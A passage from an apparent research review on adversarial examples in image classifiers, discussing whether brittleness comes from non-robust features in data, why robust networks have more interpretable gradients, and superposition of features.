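| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images gave a network that was far more robust than usual, so fragility cannot come from the training method alone. But this network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because robustified images differ from ordinary ones. With ε = 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on the ordinary test set.

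Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, the stronger test that RobustBench uses. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 was about 19%, close to the original figure, but fell to about 8% when they left out the usual random flips and crops of the training images. It was 12.37% against an attacker who could change every value by 4/255. So the robustified images help, but the effect is modest and depends on training details.

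The control result may be more surprising. The control images looked mislabelled, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, slightly more than a network trained on the robustified images. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results with other network designs, so the images do not simply encode the parameters of the network that produced them. However, the procedure for making the control images did not strictly limit how much the pixels could change, so some visible trace of *x* could have remained.

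### Labels that only a faint change supports

To close that gap, Ilyas and colleagues built two relabelled sets with a strict limit on how much each image could change. They gave each image a target class, usually a wrong one, and altered the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then used the target class as the image's label. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 of its 255 brightness steps. A person looking at the set sees, for example, a dog labelled "frog".

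In one set, they chose the target class at random for each image. In the other, the target was always the class after the original one in the list, so the target for every dog was "frog" and for every frog "horse". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

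| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also reached 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, which was collected separately, so the results do not depend on the peculiarities of one test set.

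The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes used in Restricted ImageNet. If the test set keeps those proportions, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score about 58%. The fixed-target network is unlikely to have learned to do this, since all the dogs in its training set were labeled as another class. Still, its 64.4% is less impressive than a comparison with the 10% for guessing on CIFAR-10 would suggest.

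The fixed-target set is the stronger test. With random targets, what a person sees in an image is almost unrelated to its label, so using it does little to help a network predict the label. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly. A network could fit the whole training set using visible content alone, for example by labelling dogs as frogs, but it would then get nearly every test image wrong. To classify an ordinary dog correctly, it must have learned what the attack added to the images labelled "dog", which all show deer.

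The earlier task with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones shows how this can work. Suppose an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class, leaves the strong feature alone, and gives the example the other class's label. The weak features now agree with the new label as well as they agree with the true label in natural data, while the strong feature contradicts the new label 95% of the time. Multiplying each example by its new label and averaging gives the classifier a weight of −0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. On natural data, the weak features together add about 9 to the score for the right class, with a standard deviation of 3, and the strong feature usually subtracts 0.9. The classifier is right about 99.7% of the time, even though its weight for the strong feature has the wrong sign.

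Such calculations can't establish what happens with photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that on simple bell-curve data, a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training on examples that are almost all mislabelled, but that the same is not true of the photographs in CIFAR-10.

Two further measurements by Ilyas and colleagues support their interpretation of the fixed-target result. They also scored the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. The network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of test images and the true label for 43.7%, so it had learned more from the faint changes than from the visible content. The remaining 40% matched neither label.

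They also rebuilt the fixed-target set using a robust network, one whose predictions rarely change under such small attacks. Training on that set gave 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. The effect therefore requires changes that come from a network sensitive to fragile patterns, because small changes and wrong labels alone are not enough to produce it.

The comparison between 43.7% and 16.2% probably overstates how much networks rely on those patterns in ordinary training. The attack alters each image until the standard network assigns it strongly to the target class, so the patterns may be more pronounced in these images than in natural photographs.

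### Could robust features have leaked in?

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the results, with replies. The disagreement was about what the main effect means. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt at replication failed, and that two initially sceptical commenters independently rebuilt the relabelled-set experiments and reproduced the effect.

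One worry about the random-target set is that a network could still learn ordinary, robust features from it, because a small attack can shift a robust feature slightly even though it cannot reverse it. Suppose that a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so before the attack the feature averages zero for that label. The attack shifts all of them 0.1 towards "cat", which raises the average to +0.1 and gives the network a faint but consistent signal to learn from.

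Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much could be learned this way. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set using only those features. On the ordinary test set, it scored 23.5% after training on random targets, clearly better than guessing, and 6.81% after training on fixed targets, worse than guessing.

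Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88% but does not explain where the 88% comes from. For random targets, Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. The leak would be more than a third of the 63.3%, rather than about a quarter of the 88%. Neither ratio reliably estimates the leak's share, because guessing already gives 10% accuracy, a linear classifier may miss robust features that a deep network would find, and being able to extract a signal does not show that the original network used it.

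Another result from Ilyas and colleagues also suggests a leak. When they built the random-target set with a robust network, whose attacks mostly alter robust features, training on it still gave 25.2% accuracy. The 63.3% therefore does not measure only the effect of non-robust features.

The fixed-target set does not have this problem. In the example with cats and dogs, a dog labelled "cat" has a value of −0.9 after the attack, so the feature still points away from the new label. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had designed the fixed-target set partly to avoid this problem. Goh agreed that this set gave stronger evidence, and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the 43.7% accuracy.

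### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran asked whether every adversarial example contains something useful, and found a way to construct examples that do not. He trained one network as the target of the attack and ten others of the same design from different random starting points. His attack looks for a small change that makes the target network give the chosen wrong answer while the other ten still give the right one. In symbols, it minimises

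$$L(f,\,x,\,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,\,x,\,y)\big]$$

where *f* is the target network and the *f*ᵢ are the other ten. If a change moved an image towards the target class in a way that all networks recognise, it would raise the second term. The attack therefore has to exploit the peculiarities of *f*.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with ordinary attacks and with his own. In the table, "transfer" is the share of attacks that made a freshly trained network give the same wrong answer. The last two columns give the accuracy of a new network trained on the attacked and relabelled images.

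| Attack | Success | Transfer | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, each value within 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, each value within 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean distance 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean distance 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled other networks. Networks trained on the attacked images learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, and they learned almost nothing about the true labels. He says that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs "depends on how you find them".

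When ordinary attacks could change each value by at most 8/255, the new network learned more from the visible content (40.4%) than from the faint changes (23.7%), the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Even with the Euclidean limit, which was five times as large as theirs, the faint changes were only slightly ahead. The attack and the training evidently affect which kind of feature has more influence. Still, 23.7% is well above what a network would score if it had learned only the shifted labels, so the network learned something from the faint changes in each version of the experiment.

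Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. His images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of the images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer for almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

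In reply, Engstrom and colleagues distinguished two situations. A network may put a large weight on a pattern that has no real link to the classes, in which case better training could remove the weakness. Or it may put the weight on a pattern that does predict the classes, and training it better for accuracy would then preserve the weakness. Nakkiran's examples are of the first situation, but they don't rule out the second.

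### Learning from another network's mistakes

Another objection is that the attacks may not matter. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. He kept the 18,768 images it mislabeled, with their wrong labels, and trained a new network on those alone. The new network had never seen a correct label or an altered image, but it classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

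Wallace got an even stranger result with pictures of clothes. A network trained on handwritten digits labelled each garment as a digit, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained on the garment pictures with these labels, recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that the relabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, whether or not anyone has altered the images.

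Engstrom and colleagues largely accepted this description but disputed that it was a rival explanation. A half-trained network might link green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. A new network that learns from this mistake also learns that green suggests "frog", which helps with real frogs. The new network has learned a feature from the old one, and that feature improves accuracy on new photographs only if it predicts the class in them. They also cited Nakkiran's attacks as evidence that imitation alone does not guarantee accuracy on new images. His images, too, had labels that matched the original network's outputs, but training on them taught almost nothing about the true classes.

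This reply seems right, but Wallace's experiments still limit what a person can infer from wrong labels. A network that learns from images that look mislabelled may have learned something easy to see and describe, such as a green background. The fixed-target experiment supports the stronger conclusion that the network learned something invisible to people, because the attack was too faint to change what people see and the visible content pointed to the wrong class.

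### Why one attack fools many networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even those with a different design and different training data. One would expect this if networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of photographs, but it is hard to explain if each network has its own accidental flaws.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the fixed-target set they had made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and measuring accuracy on ordinary test images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled standard networks of the designs that had learned more from this set. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since they don't fool other networks and training on them doesn't make a network accurate on ordinary images.

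*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the smallest changes that fool a network on different images lie largely in the same few directions, and that a single pattern can fool a network on many images. The review takes this as a sign that classifiers mainly exploit simple, brittle features of the data.

In tests by Li and colleagues, attacks transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. They compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that don't. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal codes to altered copies of one picture and different codes to different pictures. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

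In one test, attacks on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classifier lowered it to 0.78%. Part of the difference came from the form of the attack. When Li and colleagues just pushed the attacked image's code away from the original's, accuracy dropped to 33.20%. They concluded that the separation between training methods is not absolute.

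### Taking a very wide network apart

None of these experiments isolates a single non-robust feature. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, did so for a type of network simple enough to analyse exactly. In the limit of infinite width and very small training steps, a network's behaviour depends on a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, Θ(*x*, *x*′). It measures how much a training step on image *x*′ changes the network's output for image *x*. The fully trained network then computes

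$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

where *X* is the set of training images and *Y* their labels. Standard linear algebra splits the matrix Θ(*X*, *X*) into independent directions *v*ᵢ, each with a strength λᵢ, and this splits the network's output into a sum of separate features:

$$f(x)=\sum_i f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^{\top}Y$$

Each feature *f*⁽ⁱ⁾ takes an image and returns a number, so Tsilivis and Kempe could measure how well it classifies images on its own and how well it withstands an attack. After training for time *t*, the feature has reached a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*c*λᵢ*t*) of its final size, where *c* is the learning rate and λᵢ is the feature's strength. A feature a hundred times as strong as another therefore develops a hundred times as fast.

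The strongest features tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. On CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes, one seemed to represent the main colour of the image and another its horizontal edges. These features looked very similar across seven network designs. Many of the first 100 features, however, predicted the class well but failed under attack, and these looked random to people. Strong features develop first, so a network learns mostly robust features early in training and adds fragile ones later, as its accuracy rises.

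This is the most direct evidence that a network can use both kinds of feature, because the parts add up exactly to the network's output. But it comes from an idealised network and small tasks, either MNIST digits or two classes of CIFAR-10. Tsilivis and Kempe also used a lenient definition of "robust", counting a feature as robust if its accuracy stayed clearly above zero under a one-step attack.

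They also computed attacks from the kernel alone, using only the network's design and its training data. These attacks reduced the accuracy of real, very wide two-layer networks to 0%, about as effectively as attacks that used the trained parameters. So the weak points of such networks exist before training starts and do not come from accidents during it. But the calculation uses the particular training images, so some of the weak points could still be quirks of that sample.

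Tsilivis and Kempe could not get a classifier that was both accurate and robust by keeping only the robust features of a standard network. In an ordinary deep network trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed the kernel faster than standard training did and shifted more of the weight to the 20 strongest directions. These results suggest that robust networks develop new features in addition to relying more on the robust features that standard networks also learn.

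### Patterns in photographs or habits of supervised training?

Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features are not really useful, because they help only networks trained with labels. They rebuilt images from the features of a robust network and a standard one, as Ilyas and colleagues had done for the robustified set and its control. They trained networks on these images with each of the four methods. For the three methods without labels, they added a simple linear classifier on top of the network's internal codes. They define relative usefulness as the resulting accuracy on ordinary test images divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on the original images.

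On CIFAR-10, the worst relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. The gap was much smaller with supervised training, where robust features reached 0.880 on Tiny-ImageNet and non-robust ones 0.645. Li and colleagues therefore compare non-robust features to shortcuts that work for one way of training and fail for the others. They add that a truly useful feature, of the kind people use, should help under many ways of training.

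Their results show that networks trained without labels largely ignore the fragile patterns that supervised networks use. Those patterns may still be present in photographs. A network that learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture reduces its error most by modelling what is plainly visible, and it has no labels to link faint patterns to classes. It could easily miss a pattern that predicts the class well.

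The comparison was also uneven. Li and colleagues let the robust images change without limit, so they came to resemble the class on their label, but kept the non-robust images within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of an unrelated starting picture. A method that learns from visible content was bound to do better with the robust images.

Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels. They used a contrastive network to make images that looked like noise to people. Another contrastive network trained on these images reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network reached only 18.71% with them. Networks can therefore learn fragile but useful patterns without supervised training, though they seem to learn different patterns depending on how they are trained.

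The fixed-target experiment shows that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that go with their classes. A network whose training labels contradicted everything visible classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and it could do so only because those images contain such patterns. This remains true even if no other kind of network uses them. How heavily a network relies on the patterns varies with its training and, in Nakkiran's replications, with the attack that made the images. It is less certain that people cannot see the patterns. People do not notice a faint change to a photograph, but none of these experiments tested whether volunteers could learn to recognise the patterns when someone enlarged or isolated them.

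The overlap between the two kinds of feature also matters for explanations. Training on robustified images alone gave 85.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and training on the control images gave 87.68%, so most test images must contain enough of both kinds for a network to recognise them from either. When a standard network calls a photograph a dog, the photograph's robust features may well indicate the same label. An explanation that mentions only the ears and the tail would leave out part of what the network computed, but it would often still predict the right label.

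## Why do robust networks look easier to understand?

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns. If those patterns are what makes networks hard to understand, robust networks should be easier to understand than standard ones. Pictures made from the two kinds of network suggest that they are, since the pictures from robust networks are obviously clearer. It is harder to say why they are clearer, or how much people can learn from them about what a network will do.

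### Gradients that trace objects

The simplest of these pictures is the input gradient, which shows how fast the network's loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. Tsipras and colleagues displayed it as an image for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest but did no other processing. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

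They then let an attack change each image much more than the attacks used in training. They raised the maximum Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.314 to 4.7, a factor of 15, and the limit on Restricted ImageNet by a factor of 40. Attacks on standard networks still produced noisy versions of the original picture. Attacks on robust networks often produced something that looked like another class, such as an aeroplane turned into a bird. Even blends halfway between the original and the attacked picture looked plausible.

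Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust networks look easier to understand because the perturbation set contains changes that people do not notice. A network trained to withstand these changes becomes insensitive to some of the same things as people. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because a network and a person can ignore the same changes and still base their judgements on different features. Tsipras and colleagues also call these experiments "only exploratory".

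The effect also appears in networks made robust without adversarial training. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many copies of the input with random noise added. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) adjusted the pixels of an image to raise a smoothed classifier's score for a chosen class. The image came to resemble that class, as it does with adversarially trained networks. With a standard network, the result is usually a grainy copy of the original image.

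### Pictures of a network's features

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted one photograph until its representation nearly matched that of a second. The representation is the set of activations in the last layer before the output, from which the network computes its answer. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same approach to make their robustified images. In a standard ResNet-50, the adjusted picture still tended to look like the first photograph, so two pictures with nothing visible in common can have nearly the same representation. In a robust ResNet-50, the adjusted picture looked like the second photograph. The method also worked with the robust network when the starting image was random noise, and when the second photograph showed a kind of object that was not in the training data.

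Engstrom and colleagues also limited how much the first picture could change. In the standard network, a small change was enough to bring the two representations close together. In the robust network, they stayed far apart until the limit was much larger than the attacks used in training. Adversarial training therefore affected how the network responded to changes well beyond the small ones it directly penalises.

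The same difference appears in feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates one unit. With standard networks, the search often produced abstract patterns or barely changed the starting picture. With robust networks, it produced a recognisable concept that was the same whichever picture the search started from, and that also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly. By starting from a photograph and stopping the search early, Engstrom and colleagues could add stripes or red limbs to whatever the photograph showed.

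The match with test photographs is the most useful of these results because it links the picture to the network's behaviour on real images. The rest of the evidence is mainly examples that Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye.

### What smoothing hides

Researchers can also get clearer pictures from standard networks if they add assumptions about what a picture should look like. They can smooth the gradient, randomly shift and rotate the image during the search, or search only among natural-looking images. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) argued in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that if smoothing removes the gradient from the background, it may conceal that the network is very sensitive to changes there. Ilyas and colleagues raised a similar objection to such assumptions two years later.

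In an extreme case, a classifier might use only the feature described earlier, the brightness of every second pixel minus that of the rest. Its gradient is a checkerboard of +1s and −1s. Smoothing this gradient by averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels gives zero everywhere. No part of the image then appears to matter, although the classifier bases every answer on the pattern that smoothing removed.

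SmoothGrad, a popular method, instead averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the same image. This would leave the checkerboard intact, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that a SmoothGrad picture is the gradient of a randomly smoothed network. The picture is therefore accurate for the smoothed network, which is usually more robust than the one the researcher wanted to explain.

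Added assumptions also make it hard to know how much of a picture comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues visualised features of a standard network, VGG16, while randomly shifting and rotating the image. This improved the pictures, but they were still much harder to recognise than those from the robust network.

Robust networks also depend on human assumptions, since people choose the perturbation set. But those assumptions affect the training, so they change what the network computes, and an unsmoothed picture can show the result. This helps someone who is willing to use the robust network, but not someone who has to explain a standard network already in use, because the clear pictures come from a different network.

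### A task with two features

We can also calculate how the gradient, standard accuracy and robust accuracy change together for the bell-curve data that Ilyas and colleagues analysed. Examples of class +1 follow a bell curve centred on a point μ, and examples of class −1 follow the same curve centred on −μ. A covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the features vary.

In a simple example, two independent features have μ = (1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The first feature is large but noisy, and its sign alone gives the right label 84.1% of the time. The second is small but precise, and its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

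The most accurate classifier multiplies the features by the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. For class +1, its score has a mean of 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. But the weight vector has a length of about 20, so an attacker who can move an example by a Euclidean distance of 0.3 can lower the score by about 0.3 × 20 = 6, which reduces accuracy to 32.6%.

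The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights. The line joining the two class centres is a natural comparison, since moving along it turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. For this classifier, the angle between the two directions is 76 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, while the centres differ mainly in the first.

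Adversarial training leaves the centres where they are but replaces Σ with a larger covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, and 1/λ grows with the strength of the attack. A 1/λ of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, corresponds to training attacks with a typical size of about 0.29. The first variance then rises only from 1 to 1.19, but the second rises from 0.01 to 0.137, nearly 14 times its original value. The weights become 0.84 and 1.46, so the second feature has less than twice the weight of the first instead of 20 times.

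The table compares these two classifiers with two others. One has the highest accuracy any linear classifier can reach under this attack, and the other's gradient points exactly along the line between the centres.

| Classifier | Cosine | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under an attack of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.24 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial training, 1/λ = 0.1 | 0.66 | 90.8% | 76.9% |
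| Best linear classifier under attack | 0.87 | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| Gradient along the line | 1.00 | 85.1% | 76.8% |

Adversarial training moves the gradient towards the line and makes the classifier much more robust, but lowers its standard accuracy by almost eight points. All three changes happen because the classifier puts less weight on the small, precise feature. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the cosine rises when the centres are in the least favourable position. With these variances, this worst-case cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.61.

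However, a classifier with a better-aligned gradient can be less robust. Between the last two rows, the cosine rises from 0.87 to 1, but accuracy falls both with and without the attack. The classifier in the last row gives so little weight to the second feature that it loses information that is useful even under attack.

The model illustrates how accuracy, robustness and readable gradients could be linked, but it proves nothing about deep networks, which learn their own features and have a different gradient at every image. The line between class centres is also a poor guide to what people see in photographs, since the average of many dog pictures is a blur.

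### Why robust training changes the gradient

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to deep networks. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images form only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. A small change along this surface gives another natural-looking image, while a change at right angles to the surface moves the image off it.

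At any image, the gradient *g* of a network's output can be split into a part along the surface and a part *g*ₒff at right angles to it. A small random change *u* alters the output by about *g* · *u*. If every pixel of *u* has variance σ², the squared alteration averages σ²‖*g*‖², and the off-surface part of *u* alone contributes σ²‖*g*ₒff‖². Therefore

$$\frac{\text{average squared effect of the off-surface part of } u}{\text{average squared effect of all of } u}=\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

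The left side measures how sensitive the network is to changes that leave the surface, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that points away from the surface. So for small changes, a network is relatively insensitive to leaving the surface exactly when its gradient lies mostly along it.

This result is little more than a restatement, so we still need to explain why robust training should reduce off-surface sensitivity in particular. Srinivas and colleagues consider training that penalises large gradients in every direction. To tell the classes apart, the network's output has to change as the image moves along the surface from one class to another. Changes in the output off the surface don't help, because there are no training images there. The penalty can therefore remove the off-surface part of the gradient without making the network less accurate.

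They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and many strengths of robust training. They estimated the surface using another network, trained to compress and reconstruct images. Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it. As the strength increased, off-surface sensitivity fell steadily, while sensitivity along the surface hardly changed at first. Eventually sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

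Srinivas and colleagues scored the gradients by comparing them with those of a diffusion model trained to generate images. They measured visual similarity with LPIPS, which uses the activations of an older image classifier, AlexNet. Similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate level, then fell. On small ImageNet pictures, networks given too much robust training also lost both accuracy and similarity. The researchers conclude that gradients look most sensible when a network is robust to changes that move an image off the surface on which real images lie, but still responds to changes along it.

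This explains why more robustness does not always give better pictures, but it does not fully account for non-robust features. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier has gradients along the informative part of the images, and hypothesise that these are the gradients that look sensible to people. In the task with two features, the best possible classifier is the standard one, and its cosine is only 0.24. Any gradient meets the condition in this task, because both features are informative and the examples spread out in every direction, so no direction leads off the surface they lie on.

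Photographs may be similar. The fixed-target experiment showed that they contain faint patterns that correlate with their classes, so a gradient could follow these patterns, and lie along the surface, yet look like noise to people. The score used in the experiments would probably not detect this. Srinivas and colleagues computed the diffusion model's gradients at a noise level of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and noise that strong is likely to obscure faint patterns. The reference picture would then contain mostly coarse, visible features, and a network that relied on those would score well.

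Another experiment tested whether robust networks ignore irrelevant content that is easy to see. Researchers added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, where it carried no information about the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. The gradient is useful to a person here because it shows which part of the picture the network uses.

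### Do readable gradients make a network robust?

If robust training produces readable gradients, training for readable gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this without showing the network any attacked images. They added a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

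Here *f*ₜ(*x*) is the network's score for class *t*, and *g*(*x*, *t*) is a reference direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. The new term is smallest when the gradient of every score points in its reference direction. It does not affect the length of the gradient. λ sets the term's weight.

Nobody knows the correct reference directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several. The simplest pointed from the image towards one picture of the other class, the average picture of that class, or the most similar picture in it. A more principled version took the directions from a diffusion model.

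They report that the resulting networks were far more robust than standard ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. With little training data, or with vision transformers trained from scratch, the resulting networks were more robust than adversarially trained ones. Networks with better-aligned gradients tended to be more robust. Adding the new term to two existing kinds of adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.24% against the kind of attack used in training and by up to 5.25% against other kinds.

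The task with two features shows why this can work. On average, the direction from an example of one class to the centre of the other runs along the line between the two centres. A linear classifier whose weights follow that line is trained without attacks, yet it has 76.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 32.6% for the standard classifier. Matching the gradient to this line reduces the weight on the small, precise feature, as adversarial training does.

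Ganz and colleagues count a gradient as "readable" if it resembles particular directions, nearly all taken from whole pictures or an image generator. Large, visible features dominate those directions. The experiments show that making a network rely on coarse features makes it more robust, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. Ganz and colleagues also checked by eye whether the gradients were readable, using heavily altered images as Tsipras and colleagues had done.

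Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier penalised the length of the gradient instead of its direction, by minimising

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2^2$$

Researchers trained small networks on three collections of digits and letters and chose a value of λ that kept accuracy on ordinary images to at least 97% of its normal level. The gradients became easier to interpret, and the networks were very good at withstanding attacks designed for other networks. But they still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used the networks' own parameters. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against these attacks on pictures of house numbers.

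A network can therefore have readable gradients and still be only partly robust. This may be because the penalty applies only at the training images, and an attack moves an image a short distance away, where the gradient can be different. The results of Ganz and colleagues are more favourable, but their networks, data and training differed too much for the comparison to show that the gradient's direction matters more than its length.

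### Can people predict more from the pictures?

Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that attacks on their networks often turned a 0 or a 1 into a convincing picture of another digit. It seemed misleading to count every such change as an error, so they ran a pilot study with 11 people. The participants rated the networks' mistakes on these images as more legitimate than other networks' mistakes. This small study supports the impression that attacks on such networks change what people see.

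It tests a fairly weak kind of understanding, though. Someone can agree that an altered 0 looks like a 6 without being able to predict how the network will classify the next picture. Recognising stripes in a feature visualisation is also only a first step. The activation might also respond to fences, or only to stripes of a certain width, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations that together determine the answer. An explanation should let a person predict what the network does with new images. The earlier psychophysics experiments on feature visualisation suggest that a picture can look sensible without doing this.

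The task with two features gives an idea of how much robustness could help people predict a classifier's answers. Suppose a person can see only the large first feature and guesses that the classifier's answer will match its sign. On natural examples, the guess is right 84% of the time for the standard classifier and 93% for the adversarially trained one. If an attacker can move each example by 0.3, the guess is right only 45% of the time for the standard classifier but 95% for the adversarially trained one. An explanation that mentions only the visible feature is incomplete for both classifiers, but people can still use it to predict the adversarially trained classifier's answers well under attack.

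Real robust networks are probably further from this ideal. Faint changes still turn the leading robust network's correct answer into a wrong one on about a fifth of all CIFAR-10 images. In the small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, roughly half that share of images no longer fitted their labels. So even this network seems to respond to some patterns that people do not see, and an explanation based on visible features would fail to predict its answer on many of the attacked images.

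## Does packing many features into few neurons explain the brittleness?

The explanations so far have attributed brittleness to patterns in the photographs. A network could also be brittle if it used only features people recognise, such as ears and fur, but packed them into so few neurons that they interfered with one another. An attacker could then make the network detect an ear by slightly changing hundreds of unrelated features. The change would look like static to a person, even though each affected feature would make sense on its own. If this is why networks are brittle, people might be able to understand a non-robust network once its features were separated.

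### How small overlaps add up

A layer with *m* neurons outputs *m* numbers, called activations, which mark a point in an *m*-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for some property of the input. If feature *i* has direction *w*ᵢ and strength *a*ᵢ, the layer's activations *h* are the sum of all the *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ. At most *m* directions can be at right angles to one another, so a layer that stores more than *m* features must let some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition.

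If every direction has length 1, the network can read feature *j* by projecting *h* onto *w*ⱼ:

$$w_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference, a false signal from other features whose directions overlap with *w*ⱼ.

Networks can tolerate interference if most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose a layer stores two features in one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reads the first feature correctly unless both are present. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as the features get rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance.

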